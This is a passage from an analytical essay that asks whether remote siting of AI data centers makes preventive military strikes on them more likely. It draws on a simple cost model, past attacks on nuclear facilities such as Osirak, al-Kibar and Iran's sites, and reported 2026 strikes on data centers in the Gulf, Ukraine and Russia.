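The model in the previous section can show how much the other restraints reduce the importance of civilian deaths. There, an attacker strikes if its benefit is greater than the cost of retaliation and the cost of killing civilians combined. Suppose the benefit is 6 and civilian deaths in a city cost the attacker only 0.5, instead of the 4 assumed before. Retaliation by a weak victim costs somewhere between 0 and 10, and retaliation by a nuclear-armed one between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely. *These numbers are again illustrative.*

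| Victim | Chance of a strike, city campus | Chance of a strike, remote campus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | 55% | 60% |
| Nuclear-armed | 5.5% | 6% |

Fear of nuclear retaliation makes a strike ten times less likely, and civilian deaths then determine whether the state strikes in only one case out of 200, compared with one in 20 for the weak victim. The third premise therefore matters much less against a nuclear power, though it is not false. In both rows, moving the campus raises the chance of a strike by about 9%. For a finished campus at night, an increase of that size would outweigh the lives saved by remote siting if a strike had more than about a 1 in 3,000 chance of starting the war that killed two million people in the earlier calculation. The chance could well be that high for a strike on a nuclear power.

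The death toll could influence only leaders who are already close to striking. They would have to believe that the rival's project is a serious threat, that a strike would delay it enough to be useful, and that the victim's response would be tolerable. A president who believes all this might still refuse to kill a few hundred people in a suburb. Patell and Guest's argument suggests that the country building the AI could reduce the chance of leaders coming this close to striking, without keeping people near the chips, if it convinced its rivals that it won't use the AI to threaten their survival.

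Leaders could also come close to striking if a war had already begun. Delaney notes that attacks on American AI infrastructure would seem less outlandish if the United States and China were fighting over Taiwan. Leaders would have lost much of their fear of starting a war, and commanders would be choosing among many possible targets. The expected death toll could then influence which data center they attacked, or whether they attacked one at all.

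The toll also matters more when the victim is weak. A country without nuclear weapons or long-range missiles can't threaten its attacker with anything comparable to a nuclear war, so the attacker's restraint depends more on domestic opinion, the law and the reactions of allies. In the RAND study's more likely case, a country with AGI attacks a rival that is far behind. The attacker might then see even a nuclear-armed rival as weak, if it trusted its AI to help stop the rival's nuclear weapons.

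An attacker can also avoid a nuclear power's homeland by striking a data center in a third country. American companies run data centers in the Persian Gulf, and a government that would never fire a missile at Indiana might fire one there, expecting a weaker American response to damaged servers abroad than to an attack on U.S. soil. It would still have to consider the host country, which might stay out of the conflict if the strike destroyed only equipment but join it if the strike killed its citizens. Building the data center in the desert, where a strike would probably kill fewer people, could remove the host's strongest reason to respond.

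## What do attacks on isolated nuclear facilities show?

Governments have been deciding whether to bomb their rivals' nuclear facilities since the Second World War. Like a large AI data center, a reactor or uranium enrichment plant is expensive, takes years to replace, and may give its owner a capability that frightens other countries. Many nuclear facilities are also far from cities. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 on which a state attacked nuclear facilities or materials in a country without nuclear weapons.

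Attacks on nuclear facilities can help separate the effect of isolation from the effect of expected deaths, because attacking an isolated reactor doesn't always put fewer people at risk. A running reactor can spread radiation far beyond its fence, so an attack on an isolated one may endanger a distant city. An attack on an empty reactor near a city may kill only the people on the site.

### Osirak and the date of fueling

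On June 7, 1981, eight Israeli jets destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that France was supplying to Iraq. *Recap of Israel’s Attack on Iraq’s Nuclear Reactor, June 7, 1981* (Kroeger, 1981) puts the site nine miles south of Baghdad, much closer to a big city than a campus in West Texas would be. Yet the raid killed only ten Iraqi soldiers and one French civilian, according to Fuhrmann, which is about the toll assumed earlier for a night strike on a finished remote campus. A few miles of open ground can be enough to protect a city from an accurate attack on a target that holds nothing radioactive.

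Israel tried milder methods before bombing Osiraq. Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq* reports that Israeli agents set off explosions at a French plant in 1979, damaging reactor cores bound for Iraq, and may have murdered three engineers. These actions were close to the lower rungs of MAIM's escalation ladder, and they did not stop the project.

The day after the raid, the Government of Israel's *Letter dated 8 June 1981 from the Permanent Representative of Israel* (1981) told the UN that Israel had attacked because Iraq intended to build atomic bombs and use them on Israel, and because the reactor would start running in early July or early September. The letter said that bombing it after that would have caused "massive, radioactive, lethal fallout over the city of Baghdad" and hurt tens of thousands of people. It argued that no Israeli government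 could contemplate this, so Israel would have had to watch Iraq make its bombs. The government added that it had chosen a Sunday so that the 100 to 150 foreign experts would be away, and wrongly said that none of them was hurt.

If Israel meant this, concern for civilians would have ruled out an attack in the autumn, as the objection's second premise implies. But the same concern led Israel to attack earlier, in June, rather than call off the strike.

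There are reasons to doubt that concern about fallout determined the timing of the raid. Israel made the argument afterward, when it needed to justify the attack. Starting the reactor would also have let Iraq begin producing plutonium, so Israel had a military reason to attack before then. Prime Minister Menachem Begin faced an election at the end of the month and feared that a successor would not order the attack. Richard Wilson, a Harvard physicist who inspected the ruins in December 1982, rejected the claim that bombing the reactor once it was running would have spread fallout over Baghdad.

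Ten years later, during the 1991 Gulf War, an American-led coalition did something close to what Israel had called unthinkable when it bombed the same complex, including a small Soviet-supplied reactor that Iraq had owned for more than 20 years. A British minister told Parliament that significant contamination beyond the immediate area was very unlikely because of the reactors' design and the local terrain (Hansard, 1991). The coalition apparently judged the danger to Baghdad small, so its decision does not show how a government would act if it expected tens of thousands of deaths.

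Whether the danger to civilians gives an attacker a reason to strike a data center early depends on the source of that danger. Neighbors in a city are there before construction starts, so they restrain an attacker throughout and give it no reason to hurry. But if a nuclear reactor were built beside the data center, an attacker that wanted to avoid releasing radiation would have a reason to strike before the reactor started, perhaps while thousands of builders were on the site. In the earlier illustration, a night strike on a remote campus killed 65 people during construction and 10 after it, so a reactor that hastened an attack without preventing it would increase the number of deaths.

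Israel suffered little for the raid. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned it on June 19, 1981, in Resolution 487, which called on Israel to refrain from such attacks and open its own nuclear facilities to inspection. The Council said Iraq was entitled to redress but imposed no sanctions. The General Assembly later called the raid a "premeditated and unprecedented act of aggression", in a resolution quoted in CJPME's *June 7*. The United States suspended F-16 fighter sales to Israel but resumed them less than three months later, according to Israel National News. *The Challenges of U.S. Preventive Military Action* notes that Iraq's war with Iran limited its ability to strike back. A Chinese government considering an attack on Texas could not expect such a mild response.

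### Al-Kibar, in the Syrian desert

The closest match to a remote data center is al-Kibar, a reactor that Syria was building with North Korean help in the desert near the Euphrates River. Israel bombed it in September 2007, before it started running. There is no reliable death toll. Press reports said that about ten North Koreans died, but neither Syria nor North Korea confirmed this.

Before the attack, Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked President George W. Bush to have American forces carry it out. Bush wrote in a memoir, which Fuhrmann quotes, that the Air Force could destroy the target "no sweat". But he expected "severe blowback" from bombing a sovereign country without warning or an announced justification, and he refused.

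The United States and Israel both considered attacking a Syrian reactor that was easy to strike and had few people living nearby, but only Israel attacked. The United States had less to fear from a Syrian bomb than Israel, which was within reach of one and had fought several wars with Syria. The comparison isn't perfect, because the United States was already fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan and had other reasons to avoid a new conflict. It still suggests that a low death toll gives a government little reason to attack unless it already feels seriously threatened.

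Israel did not admit to the attack until 2018, so it gave no public justification at the time. Israeli officials reportedly worried about timing, as they had in 1981, because bombing a running reactor could have contaminated the Euphrates. The river would have carried the contamination to people downstream even if the reactor was far from a city.

Syria did not retaliate, and few foreign leaders criticized Israel. Syria bulldozed the ruins, apparently to keep inspectors from learning more. The small number of deaths may have made it easier for Syria not to retaliate, but it also wanted to hide what it had been building. A company could hardly hide the loss of a gigawatt data center.

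### Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025

Israel began a 12-day bombing campaign against Iran on June 13, 2025, saying that Iran was moving toward a nuclear weapon. The United States joined on June 22 and bombed three sites, with the stated aim of destroying Iran's ability to enrich uranium. Natanz is in open desert, and Fordow is inside a mountain near the city of Qom. The third site, the Isfahan complex, was bombed even though it is just outside a city of about two million people.

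These plants contained toxic and radioactive uranium compounds, but an attack on them could not cause a release like one from a power reactor. The head of Iran's Red Crescent said the American strikes killed nobody. The Iranian government counted more than 1,000 deaths in the whole war. Israel's targets included commanders and nuclear scientists at home in Tehran. Iranian state media reported that one strike on a housing complex there killed about 60 people, including 20 children.

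The attacks on homes are strong evidence against the third premise, because they show that Israel was willing to strike in the middle of a capital city when it valued the target highly enough. Sixty deaths is close to the 70 assumed for a night strike on a city data center.

According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the campaign destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's enrichment plants except possibly one at Isfahan. Iran had declared that plant to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, the day before the war. Diplomats believe it is in a tunnel network that the attackers also targeted.

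Nobody outside Iran can say how far the program has recovered. The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the IAEA had still not inspected the Isfahan plant and did not know its exact location or whether it held nuclear material. In June, the Associated Press' *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war* (2026) reported that the agency had also lost track of Iran's stock of enriched uranium. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) describes a meeting at which the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling".

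Bombing a data center would probably cause a similar loss of information. A government may learn something about a rival's AI work from published research, commercial products and satellite images of construction, but after a strike the rival would have good reason to hide its surviving chips.

### Bushehr, from the 1980s to the 2026 war

The fullest evidence about the role of radiation comes from Bushehr, Iran's only nuclear power plant, on the Persian Gulf coast. Iraq bombed it several times in the 1980s, while it was under construction. Its first reactor began operating in 2013. In June 2025, Israel bombed an unfinished reactor near Arak that contained no fuel, but neither Israel nor the United States attacked Bushehr. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, warned that month that a direct hit on Bushehr could force people up to several hundred kilometers away to evacuate or take shelter.

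Fear of a radioactive release is one plausible reason the attackers spared Bushehr. A release could have contaminated the Gulf, from which Arab states, several of them American allies, get much of their drinking water. Another plausible reason is that Russia built the plant and had staff there, whose deaths might have caused a crisis with Moscow. Bushehr was also a poor target for stopping a weapons program, because Russia supplies its fuel and is supposed to take the used fuel back.

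War returned on February 28, 2026, and the attackers hit nuclear facilities again, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. The stated motives were broader this time. As described earlier, the United States said it was defending Israel and itself in a conflict that had already begun. Iran also attacked Amazon's data centers during this war. Arab News' *Grossi says strikes near Iran nuclear power plant 'must stop'* (2026) reports that Iranian authorities had counted more than 1,900 deaths in the whole war by April 6. The IAEA had no reports of damage at Fordow, according to the American Nuclear Society's *IAEA provides updates on Iran nuclear facilities*.

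Bushehr's reactor again narrowly survived nearby strikes. World Nuclear News reported that a projectile destroyed a structure 350 meters from the reactor (*'Projectile' hit 350 metres from Bushehr nuclear reactor*). Satellite images showed that another strike had landed 75 meters from the edge of the site, Reuters (2026) reported on April 6. Two days earlier, the IAEA had announced the fourth such incident in a few weeks, in which a fragment killed a worker.

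The IAEA did not say who fired the projectiles. Telyashev (2026), reporting for the Russian state broadcaster Vesti, describes American attacks on military bases in Bushehr province coming steadily closer to the plant. Strikes hit the province again in July, but the head of Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, told Sputnik Arabic (2026) that they caused no casualties at the plant. Rosatom had evacuated hundreds of staff. By November it planned to bring staffing at the plant back up to 300, according to Press TV's *Rosatom to increase personnel at Iran’s Bushehr nuclear plant to 300* (2026).

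The attacks near Bushehr complicate the earlier suggestion that a working reactor might make an AI campus harder to threaten. The attackers seem to have avoided the reactor itself, but they were either willing to bomb targets nearby or careless enough to strike very close to it. A government with accurate weapons might likewise destroy the server halls on a campus, confident that it would miss the reactor a few hundred meters away. The reactor would protect the campus better against an attacker that doubted the accuracy of its weapons.

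### Radiation, neighbors and isolation compared

The table lists the struck sites and some that attackers spared. The United States considered bombing Yongbyon, North Korea's main nuclear complex, in 1994.

| Site | Setting | Danger of a large radiation release | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Osirak, 1981 | Nine miles from Baghdad | Low, because the reactor had not started | Israel destroyed it |
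| Al-Kibar, 2007 | Desert | Low, because the reactor had not started | Israel destroyed it |
| Natanz, 2025 | Desert | Low | Israel and the United States bombed it |
| Isfahan, 2025 | Just outside a large city | Low | Israel and the United States bombed it |
| Arak reactor, 2025 | Countryside | Low, because it held no fuel | Israel bombed it |
| Tehran research reactor, 2025 | Inside the capital | Substantial | Spared |
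| Bushehr, 2025 and 2026 | Coast, about ten miles from a city | High | Reactor spared, but strikes landed close by |
| Yongbyon, 1994 | About 60 miles from Pyongyang | Low, in the judgment of American planners | Spared |

Attackers struck sites with little danger of a large release of radiation, whether in the desert or beside a city, and spared the two Iranian reactors that were running. Two sites in Tehran allow an especially close comparison. In June 2025 Israel bombed a building where Iran made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, but did not bomb the city's small research reactor. Both sites had many neighbors, but only the reactor could have spread radiation among them.

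This supports a narrow version of the second premise, that the prospect of a radiological disaster may restrain governments. It gives much less support to the idea that remote siting removes an important restraint, because a data center without a reactor cannot cause such a disaster wherever it is. Remote siting mostly protects people from stray missiles and fires, and that kind of risk did not prevent the attacks on Isfahan or the building in Tehran.

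The comparison is limited because none of the nuclear plants on the list had houses as close as those beside Colossus 2. The Tehran reactor also had less military value than the centrifuge workshop, and eight sites are too few to separate all these influences.

### Isolated sites that nobody struck

The United States considered attacking China's isolated nuclear facilities in the early 1960s but did not, which suggests that isolation does not strongly encourage attacks. President John F. Kennedy was deeply worried about a Chinese bomb. According to Fuhrmann, the options discussed included sending Taiwanese saboteurs and using small nuclear weapons against the facilities. In 1963 Kennedy had a diplomat sound out the Soviet Union about joint action, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, showed no interest.

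By September 1964, American officials knew that China might soon test a nuclear bomb. President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers concluded that they would rather let the test happen than launch an unprovoked attack. China tested a bomb that October at Lop Nur, in one of the emptiest deserts on earth.

The advisers' reasons seem to have had little to do with people living near the facilities, even though some of the plants were near large cities and an effective attack would not have been confined to the desert. A State Department study had argued that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power enough to justify an attack, and that an attack might only delay the arsenal. American intelligence also did not know which plants were producing the material for the bomb. Fuhrmann adds that officials thought the military burden would be too great.

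In 1994 the United States came close to attacking North Korea. William Perry, then the defense secretary, later said that the government had been "prepared to risk a war" to stop the nuclear program. Perry and Ashton Carter, another Pentagon official at the time, wrote in 2002 that they had been highly confident of destroying the Yongbyon reactor without releasing radiation into the air. The danger was that North Korea would retaliate against Seoul, a huge city within range of its artillery. Reiter quotes the American general Gary Luck, who warned that if the United States carried out a raid like the one on Osirak, the North Koreans "will be coming south". A diplomatic agreement ended the crisis.

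The civilians who mattered most in the Yongbyon case lived in Seoul, more than 100 miles from the target and in an allied country. Moving the facility farther into the mountains would not have protected them, although moving it into a city would have made an attack less attractive. A strike on a nuclear-armed state's data center would pose the same problem on a larger scale, because it would expose the attacker's own cities to retaliation.

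In the 1980s, Indian Prime Minister Indira Gandhi approved a plan to bomb Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta but called it off at the last minute. Indian officials feared, in words Fuhrmann quotes, that "the international community would condemn us". As the objection predicts, that fear could be weaker if an attack were going to kill few people. But Bush expected blowback even over al-Kibar, so other countries may condemn a government mainly for attacking at all.

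### What predicts an attack

Individual cases can mislead because historians remember the dramatic ones, so Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected every case they could find in which a country attacked another's nuclear infrastructure, or seriously considered it, between 1941 and 2000. They included near-attacks because actual attacks are rare, and limited the targets to states without nuclear weapons. They statistically tested four explanations of why some programs drew attacks and others didn't.

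The threat the attacker perceived mattered most. Countries were more likely to attack, or consider it, when they thought the other state might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways. A history of violent conflict between the two states was a strong predictor. In the journal version of Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), the estimate for past conflict was about 2.8 times its standard error, a measure of statistical noise, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Another team reran the analysis on the original data in 2020 and got the same figure. Fuhrmann also finds that authoritarian states were more likely to be targeted, and that every non-nuclear state that was attacked was undemocratic.

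Fuhrmann and Kreps found no sign that fear of military retaliation or international condemnation deterred attackers. This weakens the argument that such fears would prevent a strike even on a remote data center, but less than it seems to, because none of the targets had nuclear weapons and their worst possible retaliation was much milder than a nuclear-armed state's. Fuhrmann's account of the China, North Korea and India cases also describes leaders who held back partly because they feared these consequences. Fear of retaliation may decide particular cases without showing up as a general pattern, especially if governments never seriously consider attacking the most dangerous opponents.

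The influences that Fuhrmann lists include the chance of success, the number of facilities and the cost of an attack, but not the number of people near a site. The effect of nearby population would be hard to test because governments often put nuclear plants in remote places for secrecy or safety, and the most secret plants may be the ones that rivals most want to destroy. After the attack on Osirak, Iraq and Iran also hid and dispersed their facilities, which made attacks harder. A simple count of attacks on remote and urban sites would not separate these effects.

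The best available evidence comes from comparisons in which hostility and the attacker's strength stay roughly the same. In 2025, the same two attackers struck Natanz in the desert and Isfahan beside a city. In 2007, the United States, though far stronger than Israel, declined to bomb an isolated reactor that Israel then destroyed. Neither comparison suggests that isolation had a large effect of its own, but a small effect could easily be missed. In the earlier model of a strike on a nuclear power, moving the campus raised the chance of an attack by about 9%, which is too small a change to detect in a study of a dozen or so attacks.

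The record shows more clearly that concentrating a program makes a strike on it more likely to succeed. Fuhrmann points out that Iraq and Syria each had one main facility, so Israel could delay either program by destroying a single building. Malin (2009), in *Using Military Force to Prevent Proliferation*, includes a short target list among the conditions for success, along with limited aims and good intelligence. A country that concentrated its AI computing in three giant desert campuses would be repeating Iraq's mistake, whether or not their isolation also made an attack more tempting.

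### What the attacks did to the programs

A strike may destroy a nuclear facility without stopping the program. Malin lists nine campaigns against nuclear programs and judges that the attackers destroyed their targets in six, but he warns that bombing has little effect on what a country's scientists know.

The effect of the Osirak raid remains disputed, partly because experts disagree about how dangerous the reactor was. Reiter collects estimates of how much plutonium it could have made each year: about 1 kilogram according to the Central Intelligence Agency, 2 according to Iraq and 8 according to Israel. Even the most advanced bomb design needs about 5 kilograms, so Iraq would have needed five years on the American estimate and less than eight months on the Israeli one. Both figures hold only if Iraq could have fooled the French technicians and international inspectors at the site, which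 Reiter doubts. Meney's *Physicist calls Iraqi effort to make A-arms unlikely* reports that Wilson, the physicist who inspected the ruins, thought the reactor was unsuitable for making bombs and that Iraq was about nine years from having a bomb.

Reiter argues that the raid on Osirak may have sped up Iraq's pursuit of a bomb. Saddam Hussein released a leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, from detention and told him to build a weapon in secret. The program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Iraq also stayed in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors could confirm that Osirak was in ruins, while work on the weapon continued elsewhere.

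Braut-Hegghammer, in *Revisiting Osirak*, reaches a more mixed conclusion from Iraqi sources. She finds that the raid led Iraq to start a covert weapons program, but also forced it to use a slower and more difficult method. Ten years later, Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability. Jeremy Tamsett thinks the raid worked, because switching from plutonium to enriched uranium delayed Iraq by years. Reiter replies that other technical problems would have kept Iraq from building a bomb by 1991 anyway.

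Saddam might have expanded the program even without the raid, because of his war with Iran. But the sources agree that he became more determined afterward and that the work continued in secret. By contrast, Syria did not rebuild its reactor after the strike on Al-Kibar, and a civil war began less than four years later.

Braut-Hegghammer (2011) argues in *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* that a state with only the beginnings of a nuclear program may find it too expensive to start again after an attack, while one that has mastered the technology can rebuild quickly and has a new reason to do so. This explanation fits both Iraq, which was somewhere between the two in 1981, and Iran, which was near the advanced end. Iran's refusal to let inspectors return to the sites bombed in June 2025 is consistent with her warning, though it doesn't prove that Iran has resumed work on a bomb.

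The United States and China are even further along in AI than Iran was in enrichment. Each has many data centers and skilled engineers, and knows how to train new models. A strike on one remote campus would therefore probably resemble an attack on an advanced nuclear program. It could destroy valuable equipment but leave the country attacked more determined, more secretive and nearly as capable.

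### How far the record applies between nuclear powers

Nearly all the attacks on nuclear facilities were against states that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. Cross-national research described by the Rising Powers Initiative, a program at George Washington University, finds that a state's risk of attack rises as it gets closer to a bomb and drops dramatically once it has one. Braut-Hegghammer notes that the few deliberate raids outside larger wars hit early programs, not ones about to produce a weapon. Both findings can be true because hers concerns air strikes and sabotage, while the cross-national research covers all kinds of military conflict.

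The nearest historical parallel to an attack by one AI power on another is the Soviet Union's confrontation with China in 1969. After deadly border fighting, Soviet leaders considered bombing China's nuclear facilities, and a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react. China had first tested a nuclear bomb only five years earlier and had few ways to deliver one to Moscow. The Soviet Union did not attack, even though it was far stronger, the two countries were openly hostile, and some of the targets were in remote deserts.

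Fuhrmann gives one example of a state firing at a nuclear-armed country's facility. During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq launched missiles at Israel's reactor near Dimona, in the Negev desert, and missed by a wide margin. Iraq was already under heavy bombardment, so it had less to lose than a government at peace.

These cases suggest that a remote data center in the United States or China would be fairly safe from a preventive attack in peacetime, because either country could retaliate. The analogy is imperfect. A Soviet attack in 1969 might have destroyed part of China's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons, but an attack on a data center would leave the victim's nuclear arsenal intact, so it should be less tempting. But a government that loses a nuclear plant may fear that the enemy is trying to disarm it before a larger attack, and losing some commercial chips might not cause the same alarm.

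Past attacks are a better guide to strikes on weaker countries. Israel attacked Iraq and Syria when neither could do much to retaliate, and the United States bombed Iran after Israel had spent a year and a half weakening Iran's allies and air defenses. These cases are therefore most relevant to data centers in countries without nuclear weapons, such as the American-owned ones in the Persian Gulf.

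## What do the attacks on data centers in 2026 show?

Iran attacked American-owned data centers in the Persian Gulf region in March 2026, and by October Russia and Ukraine were bombing each other's data centers. These attacks are more like the strikes at issue in remote siting than the nuclear cases are, because they involved no radiation. The attackers hit several sites even though those sites were in the middle of cities.

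### Iran's attacks in the Gulf

Before sunrise on March 1, the day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates. A third Amazon site, in Bahrain, was damaged the same morning, but accounts differ on the cause. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defense research institute RUSI, attributes the damage to debris from a nearby strike. The Intercept describes a drone attack on the site itself, as does *'This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race'* (2026), an Associated Press report published by Fortune. If RUSI is right, Iran may not have been aiming at the Bahrain site, which was damaged because it was close to another target. A remote data center would be less exposed to that risk.

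Amazon reported structural damage, power failures and water damage from fighting the fires. None of these accounts mentions a death at the data centers. The harm to civilians came from lost services, including banking and payments. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, Amazon said in September that it could not restore data held only at two of the three sites, although most customers had resumed work elsewhere from backups or surviving copies.

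Iranian state television said Iran attacked the data centers over their support for enemy forces. RUSI thinks it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the American or Israeli military used these particular sites. It suggests that Iran also wanted to frighten investors away from the Gulf, hurt the technology companies that drive the American stock market, and disrupt daily life so that ordinary people felt the war. If Iran did want disruption, the harm to bank customers was a reason to attack.

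On March 11, Tasnim, a semi-official Iranian news agency, published a list of dozens of facilities in the region that it considered suitable targets. The companies named included Microsoft, Google, IBM, Oracle and Nvidia. Iran also threatened Stargate UAE, an AI campus in Abu Dhabi that OpenAI and Nvidia are backing. Iran does not seem to have carried out its threats against companies other than Amazon. In October, the Council on Foreign Relations and the Associated Press still mentioned only Amazon's sites when describing Iran's attacks on data centers in the Gulf.

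Amazon may have suffered a later attack in Bahrain. Iran claimed in July to have destroyed the company's main data hub there with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Russia targets Ukraine's data centers as attacks disrupt internet access* (2026). Amazon said in September that data held only in Bahrain could not be recovered. This is consistent with Iran's claim but doesn't confirm it, because the damage in March could have had the same result. In mid-October, while the fighting was paused, Iran's security chief warned that data centers and undersea cables would be targets if it resumed.

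RUSI notes that the United States and Israel also attacked Iran's digital infrastructure, with both physical strikes and hacking. They reportedly hit data centers in Tehran. If so, both sides in this war were willing to attack data centers in or near cities.

### Russia's campaign and Ukraine's reply

Russia began striking Ukrainian data centers heavily in mid-September. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, thinks the Kremlin was looking for "alternative defeat mechanisms" after battlefield setbacks, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia intensifies strikes on Ukraine’s digital infrastructure* (2026). Russia's Defense Ministry justified the strikes by saying that the data centers "process and transmit intelligence data" for Ukraine's armed forces. It then posted a picture of a drone captioned "Digital detox" and commented "Mandatory!", as the independent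 Russian outlet Meduza reported in *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026).

Some of the targets were in ordinary office buildings in Kyiv. On September 25, a drone hit one that housed a data center of Datagroup, a telecommunications company. The attack killed four people and injured seven, including a child, TechSpot reports. Three of the dead were in a parking lot outside. Datagroup said none of its employees was hurt. The next day, Russia hit a data center in another Kyiv office building. On September 27, it struck a Kyiv data center twice and injured three people, two of them children, President Volodymyr Zelensky said, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia strikes facility twice, injuring 3 including 2 children* (2026).

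By October 8, Russian forces had damaged or destroyed the data centers of at least eight companies, according to Meduza's *Ukraine hit a data center operated by the Russian tech giant Yandex*. That day Ukraine began attacking Russian data centers too. Its drones set fire to one in Sasovo, southeast of Moscow, that belongs to Yandex, a company often compared to Google. They hit a second Yandex site in Kaluga the next day and a third in the suburbs of Vladimir on October 11. *Ukraine's Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* (Benson, 2026) reports that Kyiv called these attacks retaliation.

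Ukraine then widened the campaign to other companies. On October 14 it struck a data center that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was building in Balakovo, and on October 18 it struck one in St. Petersburg that serves the social network VKontakte.

Russia continued to attack data centers. A ballistic missile destroyed a Datagroup data center on October 19, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Overnight Russian missile strike destroys major telecom data center* (2026). On December 7, Russia's Defense Ministry said its forces had struck a data center in Kharkiv, one of Ukraine's largest cities, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Russia Strikes Data Center Providing Services to Ukrainian Forces* (2026).

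The table covers the attacks with the most detailed reports.

| Date | Target | Setting | Deaths reported | Effect on services |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 1 | Amazon, UAE and Bahrain | Amazon keeps exact locations private | None | Banking, payments and business services failed |
| September 25 | Datagroup, Kyiv | City office building | 4 | Backup sites kept services running |
| September 26 | Cosmonova, Kyiv | City office building | None | Several television channels went off the air |
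| October 8 | Yandex, Sasovo | Former factory | None | Outages across Russia |
| October 9 | Yandex, Kaluga | Industrial park | None | Part of the site stopped working |
| October 11 | Yandex, Vladimir | City suburbs | None | The site shut down completely |
| October 14 | Sberbank, Balakovo | Industrial zone, unfinished | 1 in the attack on the city | None |

The one death in Balakovo may have been unrelated to the data center. The regional governor said only that the drone attack on the city had killed one person and damaged several residential buildings, according to The Insider's *Ukrainian drones attack Russia’s largest Sberbank data center* (2026).

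### Harm from blast and harm from lost services

Nobody was hurt at Sasovo, which comes closest to what supporters of remote siting hope for. Yet the outages affected Yandex's email service, a mobile phone company, a bank and Russian Railways, Meduza reports. As Ukraine hit more sites, courts reportedly postponed hearings because they couldn't reach their databases. In Kyiv, by contrast, the Datagroup attack killed four people, but backups kept customers connected. A remote site might have saved the people in the parking lot.

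Yandex permanently lost 2.84% of the customer data in its cloud, which could amount to roughly 100,000 terabytes, according to Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026). Customers who had used Yandex's backup tools lost nothing.

Losing data center services can also cause deaths. Ukraine's foreign minister said the Russian strikes had disrupted access to air raid warnings on mobile phones. Someone who misses a warning and dies in a later attack will not be counted among the deaths from the data center strike. About 100,000 households in and around Kyiv had internet problems after the drone attack of September 23. One provider restored service to most of its customers within about two hours, while another temporarily lost nearly half its network, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *Kyiv internet providers report major outages after Russian attacks damage data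 centers*.

The attacks themselves killed far fewer people than the night strike on a city campus in the earlier illustration, which killed 70. Part of the reason is that a data center is easy to disable. The Associated Press notes that a drone with a fairly light load of explosives can do lasting damage. A small explosion also reaches fewer neighbors. The sites were also much smaller than a frontier AI campus. Yandex's largest, in Kaluga, has a design capacity of 63 megawatts, according to Xinhua's *Ukraine says it struck Russian data center, military-linked facilities* (2026). That is about a twentieth of the estimated computing power of Colossus 2.

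This weakens the case for remote siting and the objection to it by about the same amount. If an attacker can disable a city data center while killing four people, moving it to the countryside saves at most four lives. But the prospect of four deaths would not have restrained the attacker much either, so moving the data center gives up little protection.

### Whether expected deaths affected the decisions

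None of the attackers publicly explained how it had weighed civilian deaths. Russia's actions suggest that it gave them little weight. After killing four people at one Kyiv office building, it attacked another the next day, and the day after that its Defense Ministry was joking about the campaign. Officials who kept attacking after people had died were probably not close to holding back because deaths were predicted. But Russia had been bombing Ukrainian cities for years, so its behavior is weak evidence of how a government with more scruples would act.

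Ukraine is a better test, because it depends on allies who might object to civilian deaths. Its choice of targets is consistent with trying to avoid them. Two of the three Yandex sites were in a former factory and an industrial park, and no deaths were reported at any of the three. *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*, a Reuters report published by KSL, says Sberbank's most advanced working supercomputer is in Moscow. Ukraine instead attacked the bank's unfinished site in Balakovo.

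The sites' importance and Moscow's defenses could also explain these choices. Sasovo housed two of Yandex's three supercomputers, Kaluga was the company's largest data center, and Balakovo was due to become Sberbank's largest, with some 120,000 servers. Moscow is the best defended city in Russia. Four days after Balakovo, Ukraine struck in St. Petersburg, a city of more than five million people. The Balakovo site is also close to a nuclear power plant that supplies its electricity. The plant's presence did not prevent the drone attack, much as Bushehr's reactor did not prevent strikes on targets nearby. Reuters reported no damage to the Balakovo plant.

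The attacks in the Gulf are slight evidence against the idea that isolation attracts attacks. Stargate UAE was originally planned as a ten-square-mile campus, far too large for a crowded district. Iran threatened it by name but, as far as published reports show, attacked Amazon's ordinary cloud sites instead. The simplest explanation is that Amazon's sites were already serving banks and businesses, so disabling them caused immediate trouble, while much of Stargate UAE had not yet been built. Iran seems to have cared more about what a data center was doing than about who lived around it.

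These attacks make it hard to argue that putting a data center among civilians will reliably protect it during a war, but they don't show that location has no effect. No attacker in 2026 is known to have chosen between two similar data centers, one in a city and one far from people. Officials may also have rejected some targets because too many civilians would have died, and the press rarely reports such decisions.

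### Wars already under way

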